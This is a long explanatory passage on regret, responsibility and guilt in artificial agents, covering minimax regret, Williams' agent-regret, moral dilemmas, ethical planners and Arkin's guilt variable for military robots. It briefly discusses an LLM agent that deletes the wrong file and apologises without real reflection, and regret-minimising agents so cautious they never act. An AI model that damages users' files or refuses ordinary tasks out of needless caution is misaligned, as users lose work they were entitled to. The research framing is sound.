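Anna's switch from a to b results from using the worst case, rather than from comparing her action with what she could have done. If Ben were equally likely to be upstairs or downstairs, we could average the regrets instead. Unlocking the corridor would then raise the average from 1 to 2.5 for a and from 1.5 to 3 for b, so a would remain better than b. Anna would switch to c, whose average regret is 2, but adding c would never make her switch from a to b. So a supervisor can accept that responsibility depends on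 what the agent could have done, and still doubt that an agent should choose the action that minimises its worst possible responsibility.

The requirement to choose an undominated strategy is less sensitive to added options. A new strategy may rule out an old one by dominating it, but it can never make a dominated strategy acceptable.

### When likelihoods are unknown

Parker and colleagues themselves doubt whether strategies should be judged only by their worst case, since an undominated strategy might have a slightly larger worst-case regret than another but do much better at avoiding regret "overall". Suppose Ben can behave in ten ways. One strategy falls two tasks short of the best result in every case, while another falls three short in one case and achieves the best result in the other nine. Minimax regret selects the first strategy because its worst-case regret is two tasks rather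 than three.

"Overall" is hard to define in the model, because the model contains no information about how likely Ben's behaviours are. Counting cases does not solve this, because the count depends on how finely the designers describe Ben. If they treat standing to the left of a bin and standing to the right of it as different behaviours, one way of blocking Anna counts as two.

Savage reports an example from statistics that shows the drawback of guarding against the worst case. Someone sees 100,000 tosses of a biased coin and has to estimate its chance of landing heads, with a penalty equal to the square of the error. The usual estimate is the proportion of heads. The minimax estimate moves this slightly towards one half. It does better by only about 0.6% when the true chance is one half, and the usual estimate is better whenever the true chance differs from one half by 0.04 or more. Most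 people would use the proportion of heads unless they had reason to think the coin was almost fair.

Minimax regret also ignores likelihoods that everyone can judge. Savage imagined offering someone in the 1950s an even-money bet that petrol engines in American cars would be obsolete by 1970. The person might lose as much by accepting as they might forgo by refusing, so following the rule means tossing a coin, even though almost anyone would have thought it wiser to bet against obsolescence. Savage thought the rule was reasonable mainly when the worst regret it allows is small compared with what the other serious options risk. In his preface to the 1972 edition, he listed minimax rules among the "ill-founded" devices of statistics.

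Intermediate methods exist for agents that know something about likelihoods. In *Weighted Sets of Probabilities and Minimax Weighted Expected Regret* (2013), an agent considers several probability distributions, gives each a weight, and minimises the largest weighted average regret. Anna could use this method only if her designers gave her some information about how customers usually behave.

Parker and colleagues suggest that for some applications it may be enough to require an undominated strategy, without minimising worst-case regret. That would allow the reckless car to move at the junction, because its decision to move is undominated. If safety ranks above getting across, minimising worst-case regret rules out moving, because the worst regret from moving is an avoidable collision and the worst from waiting is only a missed crossing.

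The same reasoning makes the car too cautious. If the first car can see what has happened so far, its best strategy by this standard is to wait until the second car has crossed and then go. If the second car is parked and empty, the first waits until the horizon, because the model treats every behaviour of the other car as possible. If both cars follow this strategy, each waits for the other and neither crosses.

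Adding probabilities would not be enough to get the first car moving. If its designers compared strategies by the average number of values satisfied at each level, starting from the top, even a one-in-a-million chance of a collision would lower the average at the top level. No improvement in the chance of crossing could make up for that loss. To let the car cross, the designers would have to treat some risks as too small to count, or let a large enough gain on a lesser value outweigh a small risk to a greater one.

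## Moral regret and what formal regret leaves out

Savage preferred the word "loss" because "regret" suggests an emotion. Some moral philosophers think that emotion shows that people can owe something for harm that was not their fault, or for a value they were right to sacrifice.

The best-known example comes from "Moral Luck", an essay the philosopher Bernard Williams wrote for a 1976 symposium and later revised. In the revised version, reproduced on the website Information Philosopher, a lorry driver runs over a child through no fault of his own. Williams thinks the driver will feel differently from any spectator, even one sitting next to him in the cab. People will rightly try to comfort him by telling him it was not his fault, but they would have some doubts about a driver who agreed too readily. Williams called the driver's feeling agent-regret.

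### Regret, remorse and guilt

A spectator's regret is the thought that it would have been much better if things had gone differently. Anyone who knows about an event can have it. Sussman (2014), in *Is Agent-Regret Rational?*, points out that we can even regret things nobody could have changed, such as a hot summer or the impossibility of squaring the circle.

Agent-regret is regret about something one did oneself, and it includes a wish to make amends in person. Williams tests for it by imagining that insurance bought by someone else compensates the victim. The agent has agent-regret if he still feels that he should do something himself, but if the payment settles his unease, he saw the harm only as a loss that somebody had to bear.

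Remorse adds a belief that one was at fault. Someone who feels remorse thinks that she should have known better and accepts that she ought to apologise or make restitution. Sussman distinguishes remorse, in which the agent thinks mainly about the wrongful act, from guilt, in which she thinks about herself and what she deserves for it.

Moral residue is a broader term for whatever an agent still feels or owes after rightly putting one requirement above another. For example, someone who breaks a minor promise in order to help a person in need should usually make it up to the friend she let down.

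| Reaction | What it is about | Does it imply fault? | What it prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spectator's regret | an event or state of affairs | no | often nothing |
| Agent-regret | one's own action | no | a personal attempt at repair |
| Remorse | one's own wrongful action | yes | apology and restitution |
| Guilt | oneself as a wrongdoer | yes | accepting what one deserves |
| Moral residue | a requirement one did not meet | disputed | explaining, or making it up to someone |

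Philosophers disagree about the second row. In *The Purity of Agent-Regret*, Wojtowicz lists several who hold that people feel agent-regret only if they think they were, or might have been, at fault. He disagrees, because a lorry driver can be sure he drove safely and still feel differently from a bystander.

Wojtowicz also argues that agent-regret need not include any regret about the outcome. He imagines a rifleman in a firing squad who believes the convict deserved to die but regrets having killed him. Firing squads often load one rifle with a blank so that each member can tell himself he did not fire a fatal shot. The practice would make little sense if the members could regret only the execution itself.

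### Whether agent-regret is rational

The driver and a bystander may agree about every fact of the accident, including that nobody was at fault. If luck alone put the driver, and not the bystander, behind the wheel, it is puzzling that he should reproach himself when nobody else has grounds to.

Sussman considers several ways to explain the feeling without accepting that it is rational. One appeals to fairness. The driver chose an activity that puts other people at risk, and he benefits when it goes well, so perhaps he should bear more of the cost when it goes badly. But insurance could cover that cost, and agent-regret would remain after it paid.

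Another possible explanation for agent-regret is self-doubt. Most people judge themselves leniently, so a decent driver will suspect that he was at fault until someone less biased clears him. An unnecessary apology also does less harm than failing to make one that is due. This would explain why friends can eventually talk the driver out of his agent-regret, and why we would think badly of someone who never felt it. However, it treats agent-regret as a precaution in case one was at fault, so it does not explain why someone who knew he was blameless should feel it.

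Sussman's own defence starts from the fact that the driver, though innocent, was a threat to the child. A passer-by who saw the accident coming might have been entitled to ram the lorry to stop it. By luck, people who had not wronged each other were briefly enemies. Afterwards they need to acknowledge together that they no longer are. No ritual exists for this, so they use the ritual of apology. The driver's apology need not express any resolve to drive differently, because he drove well.

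This explains why the driver should apologise in person, which the argument from fairness does not. It is less convincing for a guest who accidentally breaks a vase, since it is a stretch to call the guest and the host enemies, even briefly.

Williams gives a more general reason. He thinks our sense of who we are depends on what we have done, including what we did unintentionally. In his view, a person who treated all the unintended harm he caused as something for an insurance fund to cover could not keep his identity as an agent.

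### The lorry driver in the formal model

The analysis below applies Parker and colleagues' definitions to the lorry driver, a case they do not discuss. Suppose the driver has the value "nobody is killed" at the top level and "the delivery arrives" below it. He can drive carefully or stay at the depot, and the child can stay on the pavement or run into the road. He drives carefully, the child runs out and is killed, and the delivery does not arrive.

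The driver is passively responsible for the death, because the child would have lived if he had stayed at the depot. He is not actively responsible, because the child could have stayed on the pavement. He also has a weak excuse, because if the child had done so, the delivery would have arrived and driving would have been better than staying at the depot. He is therefore passively but not inexcusably responsible for the death, which appears to match agent-regret without guilt.

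But the match is not very informative, because a speeding driver can have the same excuse. Suppose he speeds to arrive on time and kills a child whom he would not have hit if he had driven slowly. If no child had run out, speeding would have got the delivery there on time and driving slowly would not, so he has a weak excuse too. We would expect the careful driver to feel agent-regret and the speeding driver to feel guilt, but having a weak excuse does not distinguish them.

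Stricter definitions go wrong in the opposite direction. The careful driver has a strong excuse if an accuser says he should have taken another route, since a child might have run out there instead. But he has no excuse if the accuser says he should have stayed at the depot, because the most he could have gained by driving was a delivery. De Giacomo and colleagues' single-value definition does not excuse him either, since staying at the depot never kills anyone. To excuse the careful driver and not the speeding one, the model would need a standard of reasonable care, or at least information about how likely each was to kill someone.

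Formal regret also differs from agent-regret in that it can be used to choose actions. An agent that minimised its worst-case regret would never leave the depot, because the worst result of driving is an avoidable death. The lorry driver's agent-regret does not commit him to giving up driving, or even to driving more slowly.

Formal regret also does not depend on who did the harm. Suppose a passenger saw the child and could have warned the driver in time. If the passenger has the same values as the driver, his formal regret is the same. Williams partly allows for this. He says that a spectator in the cab might feel as the driver does to the extent that he thinks he could have prevented the accident. Williams calls this "an agent's thought", and formal regret represents it well. But the driver also has the thought that he himself killed a child, which the passenger does not share.

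Wojtowicz's rifleman may have only this further thought. Suppose several of the squad's bullets were fatal, so the convict would have died even if he had held his fire. If the rifleman's values concern only whether the convict lives or dies, the history would have satisfied the same number of them had he not fired, and his formal regret is empty. If he were a machine, his designers could add the value "this rifleman never kills anyone", and he would then have formal regret about firing. But they would have to decide in advance which of his actions warranted a value of this kind.

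### Moral luck

The lorry driver's case is closely related to moral luck. Nagel's *Moral luck* (1976) describes this as occurring when we correctly judge someone morally even though much of what we judge them for was beyond their control. In a standard example, two normally conscientious drivers forget to have their brakes checked. Both sets of brakes fail, but only one driver has a child in his path. If we are right to judge that driver more harshly, luck has made a moral difference.

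Under the formal theory, if both drivers know only that their brakes might be faulty and that either might meet a child, they anticipate the same responsibility and the same regret before they set out, because anticipation takes in everything that might happen. Afterwards, only one of them is responsible for a death. A designer comparing strategies in advance can therefore ignore luck, but a supervisor judging a finished history has to take it into account.

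Minimising anticipated regret resembles a principle that Williams quotes from the political philosopher John Rawls, that a rational person should act so that "he need never blame himself no matter how things finally transpire". Rawls compares a person's duty to his future self with a duty to someone else. Williams replies that, taken seriously, the comparison requires great caution, because a trustee may not gamble with children's money even if the children would keep the winnings. A regret-minimising car shows the same caution when it keeps waiting at the junction.

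Williams also thinks the principle overlooks how a choice can change the standards by which a person later judges it. He imagines a painter, loosely based on Gauguin, who chooses to paint rather than stay with people who need him. If the painter succeeds, that success will give much of the meaning to the life from which he judges his decision, so he cannot deeply regret it. If he turns out to have no gift, he will regret the decision more than anything else. Williams argues that only success can justify the decision to the painter, and that the painter cannot know in advance whether he will succeed.

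How the project fails also matters. An injury on the way to Tahiti would end it without showing that the painter was wrong to try, but a lack of talent would show that he was. Formal regret cannot represent either point directly, because it evaluates every history against the same value base, and "he becomes a great painter" is equally false whether he lacks talent or breaks his hand. A fixed value base is reasonable for a cleaning robot, whose work does not change its values.

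### From regret to moral dilemmas

Jean-Paul Sartre described a student in wartime France who wanted to join the Free French forces, but whose mother depended on him. Whichever he chose, he would probably have felt bad about not doing the other. Williams and the logician Ruth Barcan Marcus argued from such feelings that some moral conflicts are real. On this view, the student fails to do something he ought to do whatever he chooses, so his conflict is more than uncertainty about which requirement matters more. Greenspan (1983) explains Marcus's position with a doctor who has two patients in equal need and ought to save each of them, although he cannot save both.

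In *Ethical Consistency* (1965), Williams compared conflicts between obligations with conflicts between beliefs. A person who holds two beliefs that cannot both be true must simply give one of them up. But Williams held, as Foot explains in a reply to him, that an obligation that gives way to another leaves a remainder.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Dilemmas* sets out the argument from residue in detail. In a slightly condensed form, it runs as follows:

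1. Whichever requirement the agent acts on, she will feel remorse or guilt about the other.
2. The feeling will be appropriate in either case.
3. Remorse and guilt are appropriate only if the agent has done something wrong.
4. Therefore she does something wrong whichever requirement she acts on.

The first premise is psychological and plausible for many people. But Foot, in *Moral Dilemmas Revisited*, argues that feeling guilty does not show that one is guilty. The encyclopedia suggests that moral emotions may be automatic reactions to breaking a norm, which people have whether or not breaking it was justified. The argument therefore depends on the second premise.

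According to the encyclopedia, Terrance McConnell and Earl Conee think the second premise begs the question. Almost everyone agrees that Sartre's student should feel bad, but he might appropriately feel regret rather than remorse, and regret can be just as intense. An army medic who has to amputate a soldier's leg without enough anaesthetic will intensely regret the pain she causes, but will not think she did wrong. Remorse partly consists of the belief that one has done wrong, so anyone who says that remorse is appropriate has already assumed the conclusion. *How Should One Feel?*, a 2002 dissertation, goes further and denies that a truly admirable agent would have such painful feelings about herself.

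The third premise has counterexamples. The encyclopedia describes a careful driver, Bill, whose car kills a boy who sleds out in front of it. Bill did nothing wrong, yet it would be strange if he calmly said that he had nothing to feel guilty about and owed the boy's parents no apology. Making it up to someone does not require wrongdoing either. A coach who rightly picks one player over another may still make it up to the one left out by encouraging her and giving her advice.

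In "Moral Luck", Williams describes the regrets that follow a moral conflict as agent-regrets. This weakens the argument, because the lorry driver has agent-regret without having done wrong, so the student's agent-regret does not show that he did wrong either. Ostinelli (2009), in *I dilemmi morali e il significato del rincrescimento*, likewise argues that agent-regret is not enough to prove that there are genuine dilemmas. A defender of the argument would have to show that the student should feel guilt or remorse, but whether those feelings are appropriate is already in dispute.

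### Two duties and one action

Accepting the conclusion would also create a logical problem. Suppose the doctor ought to save the first patient and ought to save the second, but cannot save both. According to a principle called agglomeration, if he ought to do each, he ought to do both. If "ought" implies "can", then he can do both, which contradicts the assumption that he cannot. Williams avoided the contradiction by giving up agglomeration. Beirlaen, in *Ethical Consistency and the Logic of Ought*, considers rejecting every use of the principle too crude and proposes a version that depends on what the agent can do.

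Parker and colleagues' consistency requirement works similarly. Anna, who had time for only one task, was responsible for each undone task but not for the pair. Their theory can therefore record conflicting values without requiring the impossible.

Marcus's account of consistency also suits the formal model. She calls a set of rules consistent if there is a possible situation in which people could obey all of them. Rob the childcare robot could satisfy all his values with two toys but not with one. By this standard, his values are consistent and the conflict comes from his circumstances.

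It is open to question how much depends on whether dilemmas exist. Sayre-McCord (2013), in *A Moral Argument Against Moral Dilemmas*, uses "wrong" for an action that is an appropriate ground for blame or guilt. He notes that the less the word implies, the less it matters whether some agents must do wrong. The objections above count against the claim that an agent in a conflict must deserve guilt, but they leave open the weaker claim that she may still owe something to the person she let down.

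### When the higher value wins

The promise-breaker case shows how formal regret treats this weaker claim. The example again applies Parker and colleagues' definitions but is not one of theirs. Suppose an agent has the value "the injured person gets help" at the top level and "the promise is kept" below it. She can satisfy either but not both, and nobody else can affect the result. She helps the injured person.

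Her regret relative to keeping the promise is {help, ¬promise}, which ranks above ∅ because the value she satisfied is more important than the one she violated. Her regret relative to her own choice, which produced the best available history, is ∅. Her worst-case regret is therefore ∅, the same as if she had satisfied both values.

Formal regret has the same result when the conflicting values are equally important. In William Styron's novel *Sophie's Choice*, a guard at a Nazi camp tells Sophie to choose which of her two children will live, and says that both will die if she refuses. If "the first child lives" and "the second child lives" are on the same level, saving the first gives her the regret {first, ¬second} compared with saving the second. This set contains one satisfied value and one violated value, so it scores 1 − 1 = 0 and also ranks equal to ∅. By the formal measure, Sophie therefore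 has something to regret only if she refuses to choose.

This agrees, as advice, with philosophers who deny that there are dilemmas. They say Sophie is required to save one child or the other, and does what she should if she saves either. But this is plainly inadequate as an account of what she would have to regret afterwards.

According to Williams, someone who feels regret always wishes that events had gone differently, and she may wish that she had never faced the choice. But she need not wish, all things considered, that she had chosen differently. Worst-case formal regret measures only how much better another choice would have been by the agent's whole value base, so it can represent the wish to have chosen differently but not the wish never to have faced the choice.

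Even so, the theory does represent the broken promise. The set {help, ¬promise} includes it, and the agent is passively responsible for breaking it under the single-value definition. It disappears only when the theory keeps just the worst set. A robot could keep the other sets too and report, for example, that because someone needed help, it broke a promise it could have kept.

Not every unmet requirement should leave an agent with something to make up for. Fives (2024) argues that Williams needs a further step to explain why someone should regret not acting on an outweighed reason. Kahn (2011), in *Conflict, Regret, and Modern Moral Philosophy*, distinguishes outweighed reasons from cancelled ones. A friend who releases someone from a promise cancels the reason to keep it. If an emergency only outweighs that reason, the reason remains, which may be why there is still something to regret.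 Designers can express this difference by writing the value as "the promise is kept unless the friend waives it". Failing to do what was promised then violates the value in an emergency, but not after the friend has waived the promise.

A record of the violation does not determine what the other person can justifiably complain about. Sussman describes a doctor who rightly neglects one patient to treat several others. The doctor may owe the neglected patient an explanation, a hearing and extra help later, but Sussman thinks the patient's anger is ultimately unjustified. Williams would probably disagree. He thinks that when a politician's justified act involves cheating or injuring people, their complaints may also be justified, and he calls it patronising to say they are too closely involved to see the whole picture. Both philosophers could accept the same formal description of the doctor's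 choice, because it does not specify whether the patient has been wronged.

Designers could also require the agent to make amends. In the notation for values, one could write

G(broken → F amends)

which means that whenever a promise is broken, the agent eventually makes amends. An agent with this value would have formal regret if it broke a promise for a good reason and then, with time to spare, did nothing for the friend. But the designers would have had to add the duty themselves, since the definition of formal regret contains no such duty. In agent-regret, as Williams describes it, the wish to make amends is part of the feeling.

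## Machines that reason with regret or guilt

The agents in the earlier sections use regret to compare the outcome of a choice with what another choice would have achieved. Other researchers use regret, or something like guilt, differently in a machine's decisions. One approach starts from hypothetical retrospection, a procedure the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson developed for moral choices with uncertain outcomes.

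Kolker, Dennis and colleagues (2023), in *Uncertain Machine Ethical Decisions Using Hypothetical Retrospection*, explain the method with one of Hansson's examples. Someone can either take an apple or toss a coin. Heads wins a free holiday in Hawaii and tails wins nothing. Hansson asks the person to imagine each possible future and look back from it at the decision. If he wins the holiday, he has nothing to regret. If he loses, he has the worst of the three outcomes, but he can still defend his decision because he had a good chance of something far better than an apple. If he takes the apple, he has given up that chance and has no such defence. He should therefore toss the coin.

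Nobody can trace every consequence of a decision, so Hansson recommends looking for the most probable developments that would be hardest to defend. Like Savage, he avoids the word "regret". People often regret things they did not do, or could not have known were wrong. Kolker and colleagues use "negative retrospection" for the narrower finding that the decision itself was flawed.

### Arguments and attacks

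Kolker and colleagues turned the procedure into a program. For each possible outcome of each action, the program generates an argument that it was acceptable to perform the action, even though it led to this outcome. It then looks for arguments that attack this one. Suppose action a could lead to outcome h, and action a′ to outcome h′. Under a given moral theory, the argument from h attacks the argument from h′ if

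- h′ violated the theory and h did not, and
- a′ was more likely than a to violate the theory.

Under a utilitarian theory, the conditions for an attack are that h has greater utility than h′ and that a had greater expected utility than a′. An attack represents negative retrospection, because a better result was possible and the agent could have foreseen that the other action was the better choice. The program picks the action least likely to lead to an outcome open to attack.

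*Uncertain Machine Ethics Planning* (Kolker, Fraga Pereira and colleagues, 2025) extends the method from single actions to whole strategies, called policies. Its example is a company that can make a beauty product or research a drug that has a 50% chance of saving lives. Suppose, for illustration, that a new drug is worth 100, the beauty product 1 and failed research 0. The expected utility of research is then 50.

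| Outcome | Could the other choice have ended better? | Did the other choice have greater expected utility? | Open to attack? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beauty product | yes | yes | yes |
| Research succeeds | no | no | no |
| Research fails | yes | no | no |

The company should research the drug. If the research fails, the beauty product would have been better, but the company took a reasonable risk and has nothing to regret. If the chance of success were only 1 in 1,000, the expected utility of research would be 0.1. The company could then defend making the beauty product, but it could not defend researching the drug if the research failed.

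With these numbers, the method selects the same action as maximising expected utility. It always does when utility is the only consideration, because no argument can attack an action with the greatest expected utility, and every other action has at least one outcome open to attack. The method can select a different action only when the program uses several moral theories.

The 2023 paper tests this with an automated university library. A student is revising the night before a test, and the system could recommend a book that all the other students have borrowed. The recommendation would raise the student's chance of passing from 0.3 to 0.54, but it would use the other students' data without their consent, with a 0.05 chance that they would find out.

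If only passing matters, the program recommends the book. If the designers also add a rule against misusing data, every outcome of recommending the book is open to attack under that rule. Saying nothing is open to attack only if the student fails, which has a probability of 0.7. The program therefore says nothing, though no choice is fully defensible.

Kolker and colleagues think people will find this kind of reasoning easy to follow because it resembles an ordinary dispute. An accuser says that another action would not have broken a certain principle. The agent replies that the other action was more likely to break a different principle, and that it would make the same choice again. Parker and colleagues use a similar accuser and excuse, but their agent only has to name one possible case, however unlikely, in which its choice would have done better.

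### Should Hal steal the insulin?

The main example in the 2025 paper is an old dilemma about Hal, a diabetic who has lost his insulin through no fault of his own. His neighbour Carla has some, but he does not have her permission to take it.

In the simpler version, Hal will get a delivery in two hours. If he waits, he has a 0.6 chance of dying in each hour, so his overall chance of dying is 0.84. If he steals the insulin, there is a 0.6 chance that both of them live, a 0.15 chance that only Hal dies, a 0.15 chance that only Carla dies, and a 0.1 chance that both die. With each death worth −10, the expected utility is −8.4 for waiting and −5 for stealing.

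Suppose the planner uses two theories of equal rank, utilitarianism and an absolute rule against stealing. Waiting is open to attack under utilitarianism whenever Hal dies, so its "non-acceptability" is 0.84. Stealing is always open to attack under the rule, so its non-acceptability is 1. Hal should therefore wait, although he will probably die. The method accounts for how likely an objection is but not how serious it is, so a certain theft outweighs a probable death.

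Kolker and colleagues ran their experiments on a larger version. The delivery is 200 minutes away, and Hal has a 0.6 chance of dying in each ten-minute step without insulin. If he goes to Carla's house, he has a 0.2 chance of being caught and forced to wait. If he takes her insulin, she has a 0.1 chance of dying in each step. One theory considers only Hal's welfare and another only Carla's.

| Theories | Policy chosen | Non-acceptability |
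|---|---|---|
| Hal's and Carla's welfare, ranked equally | steal | 0.109 |
| Carla's welfare ranked above Hal's | wait | 0 |
| Hal's welfare ranked above Carla's | steal | 0 |
| Both ranked equally, with a rule against stealing | steal | 0.237 |

The figure of 0.109 matches the probability that Hal steals the insulin and Carla dies. To steal it, Hal apparently has to survive two steps and avoid being caught, which has a probability of 0.4 × 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.128. Carla then has 18 steps without insulin, and her probability of dying is 1 − 0.9¹⁸, or about 0.85. Multiplying the two probabilities gives 0.109. Kolker and colleagues suggest that the figure is probably due to outcomes in which Hal steals the insulin but dies anyway. This can't be right under their own definition, because no other policy gave Hal a better chance of living, so nothing attacks those outcomes on his behalf.

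The same calculation explains the last row. Adding the rule against stealing raises non-acceptability by 0.128, which is the chance that Hal lives long enough to steal anything. Waiting would score close to 1, because he would almost certainly die before the delivery, so the planner selects stealing. In the simpler version, any attempt to steal succeeded, and the rule was enough to make him wait. The rule matters less here only because Hal will probably fail to break it, and anyone who thinks it is wrong even to attempt theft would find that a strange reason to permit the attempt.

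In two further runs, Kolker and colleagues made getting insulin a goal and limited the expected cost of reaching it. The planner then chose the best policy for Carla within that limit. This policy's non-acceptability was 0 even when they included the rule against stealing, presumably because every policy within the limit involved stealing. As with minimax regret, the assessment of a choice can depend heavily on which alternatives the designers include.

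The experiments took less than a tenth of a second on a laptop, but the problem had only 286 combinations of state and time. A policy can have exponentially many possible histories, and the program compares arguments from all of them. Kolker and colleagues recommend the program for small problems that need more ethical scrutiny.

### Risks that were reasonable when taken

Weak excuses don't distinguish the careful lorry driver from the speeding one, but this method can because it uses probabilities. Suppose a late delivery is worth 1, an on-time delivery 2 and a death −1,000,000. Only the speeding driver can arrive on time.

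| Choice | Chance of killing a child | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|
| Stay at the depot | 0 | 0 |
| Drive carefully | 1 in 10 million | 0.9 |
| Speed | 1 in 100,000 | −8 |

If the careful driver kills a child, staying at the depot would have been better, but it had lower expected utility, so no argument attacks his decision. If the speeding driver kills a child, the arguments for driving carefully and for staying at the depot both attack his decision. Unlike minimising worst-case regret, the method would not keep the careful driver at the depot for ever.

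But the result depends on measuring the value of a life in deliveries, the kind of trade Grandi and colleagues wanted to rule out when they rejected weights. The 2023 paper offers the alternative of sorting utilities into classes, so that no amount of utility in a lower class can make up for a loss in a higher one. Kolker and colleagues acknowledge that the higher class then takes priority however small the probabilities are. If death were in a higher class than deliveries, the careful driver would be open to attack for not staying at the depot.

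The speeding driver is also blameless if he arrives on time without hurting anyone, because no other choice could have ended better. An assessment made after the day is over therefore still depends on luck, as it does under the formal theory.

Formal regret holds the behaviour of other agents fixed and compares the outcome with what another choice *would* have achieved, whereas Kolker and colleagues' program compares each outcome with every outcome that another choice *could* have had. Anna is not passively responsible for the dry plants if Ben would have blocked her anyway. But if there had been a fair chance that he would not block her, her decision not to try is open to attack, because trying had better prospects and could have worked.

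Negative retrospection is therefore a judgment about Anna's decision rather than her connection to the outcome. It helps determine what she should have done, but a supervisor who wants to know whether Anna's inaction made a difference still needs passive responsibility.

The method also needs probabilities that Anna does not have. The 2023 program accepts rough verbal estimates, using a scale from the intelligence analyst Sherman Kent on which "probable" means 75%, give or take 12 points. Anna's designers might be able to make such an estimate after watching customers for a few weeks.

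### Regret as something an agent knows

One of the Toulouse researchers had worked on regret well before the papers on responsibility. In their 2009 conference paper *A Logic for Reasoning about Counterfactual Emotions*, Lorini and Schwarzentruber set out to define emotions that depend on imagining what might have been. They wanted artificial agents that could reason about their users' emotions and express some of their own.

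They used STIT logic, whose name stands for "seeing to it that". In this logic, [J]χ means that the choices of group J guarantee χ whatever anyone outside the group does. Agent i could have prevented χ if χ is true and the other agents' choices did not guarantee it:

χ ∧ ¬[everyone except i]χ

This has the same form as passive responsibility. Regret adds a desire and knowledge. An agent that knows it could have prevented χ regrets χ if it wants χ to be false, and rejoices if it wants χ to be true.

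In one example, two agents look after a plant that dies if both water it or neither does. If both water it, each could have saved it by doing nothing. Each agent regrets the plant's death if it wanted the plant to live and knows what happened. Under the later definitions, each would be passively responsible even if it did not care about the plant or never found out.

Under this definition, a person can regret a choice even if it was reasonable. In another example, a player of rock-paper-scissors plays rock and loses to paper. He regrets losing because he could have won with scissors, although he had no reason to prefer scissors when he chose. The same is true of every game he loses. Kolker and colleagues' program would find no flaw in his decision if his opponent was equally likely to play rock, paper or scissors. People sometimes regret losing such games, so Lorini and Schwarzentruber's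 definition may describe human regret better but be a worse guide to whether a decision was good.

The logic implies that an agent always knows whether it regrets something, unlike people, who can take years to realise that they regret a decision. A journal version, *A logic for reasoning about counterfactual emotions* (2011), also covers disappointment.

### A guilt variable for military robots

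In the same year as the conference paper, *An ethical adaptor* (Arkin and Ulam, 2009) described a prototype that used guilt to change a robot's behaviour as it operated. Ronald Arkin's laboratory at Georgia Tech was working on military robots with US Army funding, but he and Ulam thought the method could also suit robots that care for elderly people.

The adaptor worked alongside an "ethical governor", which checks a lethal action before the robot carries it out. As *Moral Decision-making in Autonomous Systems* (Arkin, Ulam and Wagner, 2016) describes it, the governor blocks any action that the laws of war prohibit, such as attacking cultural property, and any action that the rules of engagement do not require. If the action passes both tests, the governor searches for the weapon and firing position that offer the best chance of hitting the target with the least damage to anything else.

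The governor can act only on what the robot expects to happen, while the adaptor responds to what happened. According to *guilty robots make it into nyt* (2009), a blog post about the *New York Times*'s coverage of the project, Arkin considered remorse, compassion and shame before choosing guilt, because guilt can involve condemning a specific action and lead to constructive change. The robot assesses the damage after it fires, and its guilt level rises if it has killed or injured noncombatants or damaged civilian property. As the level rises, the robot may switch to weapons that are less likely to cause such harm, or refuse to fire.

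In Barker's *Robotic Guilt*, another blog post about the newspaper's coverage, guilt depends instead on the gap between the destruction the robot expected a weapon to cause and the destruction it did cause. If that is right, the guilt variable measures the error in the robot's forecast. A robot that correctly predicted many civilian deaths would then register no guilt for them, and only the governor could have prevented the attack.

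Neither account has the robot check whether it could have done better. Suppose it had two weapons and chose the less destructive one, but a civilian died. Its formal regret might be empty, since the other weapon would have killed at least as many people, but its guilt level could still rise. In this respect the guilt level is closer to agent-regret, which also does not require fault. But the robot makes no amends, and its guilt level affects only what it does next.

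Arkin and colleagues assumed that robots would eventually identify targets accurately, though they said the technology of the time could not do this in most situations. Communications of the ACM reported that it was unclear whether or when the US Defense Department would use Arkin's system.

### Computing regret, acting on it and feeling it

A claim that a machine "has regret" could mean that it computes regret, that it behaves as if it regrets something, or that it feels regret. In people, these often go together. In *The involvement of the orbitofrontal cortex in the experience of regret*, Camille, Coricelli and colleagues gave people a simple gambling task. Healthy participants reported emotions consistent with comparing their result with what they might have won, chose to minimise future regret, and learned from the experience. *Regret from cognition to code* (Dix and Kefalidou, 2021)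 describes regret as a combination of simple learning, imagination, emotion and counterfactual reasoning, whose purpose is to help us learn from mistakes.

Machines can have some of these parts without the others.

| System | Does it compare its choice with alternatives? | How does this affect its behaviour? |
|---|---|---|
| Parker and colleagues' agent | yes, against the same behaviour of others | it avoids choices with large worst-case regret |
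| Kolker and colleagues' planner | yes, using probabilities | it avoids choices it would probably be unable to defend |
| Lorini and Schwarzentruber's logic | yes, given what the agent knows | not at all, unless designers connect it to a planner |
| Arkin and Ulam's adaptor | no | the robot becomes more cautious after causing harm |

The first two systems use regret before acting, and nothing in their definitions makes them behave differently after a bad outcome. The adaptor changes a robot's behavior only after a bad outcome. A designer who wanted a robot to do both would have to combine a planner with something like the adaptor.

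An AI agent built on a language model may delete the wrong file and then write that it is sorry and should have checked first. Language models are trained on large amounts of human writing, which is full of apologies, so the model could produce this one without having compared its action with any alternative.

To test whether an agent's apology for losing a file reflects a comparison with what it could have done instead, researchers could keep the loss the same and vary whether the agent could have avoided it. They could also falsely tell the agent that it had deleted a file, to see whether it apologises for things it did not do. To test whether the apology affects behaviour, they could give the agent a similar task afterwards and see whether it checks first. An agent that passed all these tests would express regret at the right times and act on it, which would be more useful to its users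 than an apology alone.

None of these tests would settle whether the agent feels anything. In 2009, Georgia Tech's *Giving Robots a Humane Touch* described the adaptor as "modeled on human feelings of guilt". Arkin and Ulam modelled one effect of those feelings, which is that a person who has done harm becomes more careful. If they had named the variable "caution", the robot would have behaved the same way. Even if guilt is only a state with the right causes and effects, so that a machine with a sufficiently rich version of them would have it, a number that rises after damage and restricts the choice of weapons has very few of the causes and effects of human guilt. It involves no understanding that someone has died and no wish to have acted otherwise.

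## Whether an artificial agent can be blamed

The definitions in the earlier sections let a supervisor work out which violations Anna could have prevented and whether she has an excuse for them. The Toulouse papers differ on whether anyone may then blame her. In the toy-sharing paper, Grandi and colleagues treat causal responsibility for a violation as enough for blameworthiness, and they consider an agent praiseworthy if it could have violated a value but did not. In the junction paper, Parker and colleagues, the same three researchers, say that causal responsibility is not enough for moral responsibility, even when combined with knowledge.

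On the first answer, an agent can be blameworthy even when it could not have done better. Suppose it matters most that each child has a toy, and Rob, the childcare robot, gives his only toy to Beth. Adam then has nothing, and the shares are unequal. Rob could have prevented the first violation by giving Adam the toy and the second by keeping it, so on this answer he is to blame for both. But he had no better option, and we would not blame a human childminder who did the same.

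### Degrees of blameworthiness

Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner (2018), in *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility*, give a richer definition that uses probabilities and costs. Suppose an agent performs action a, and φ is a bad outcome. For each alternative a′, we first work out how much more likely a made the outcome:

δ(a, a′) = max(0, Pr(φ if a) − Pr(φ if a′))

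We then reduce this figure if the alternative would have cost the agent more:

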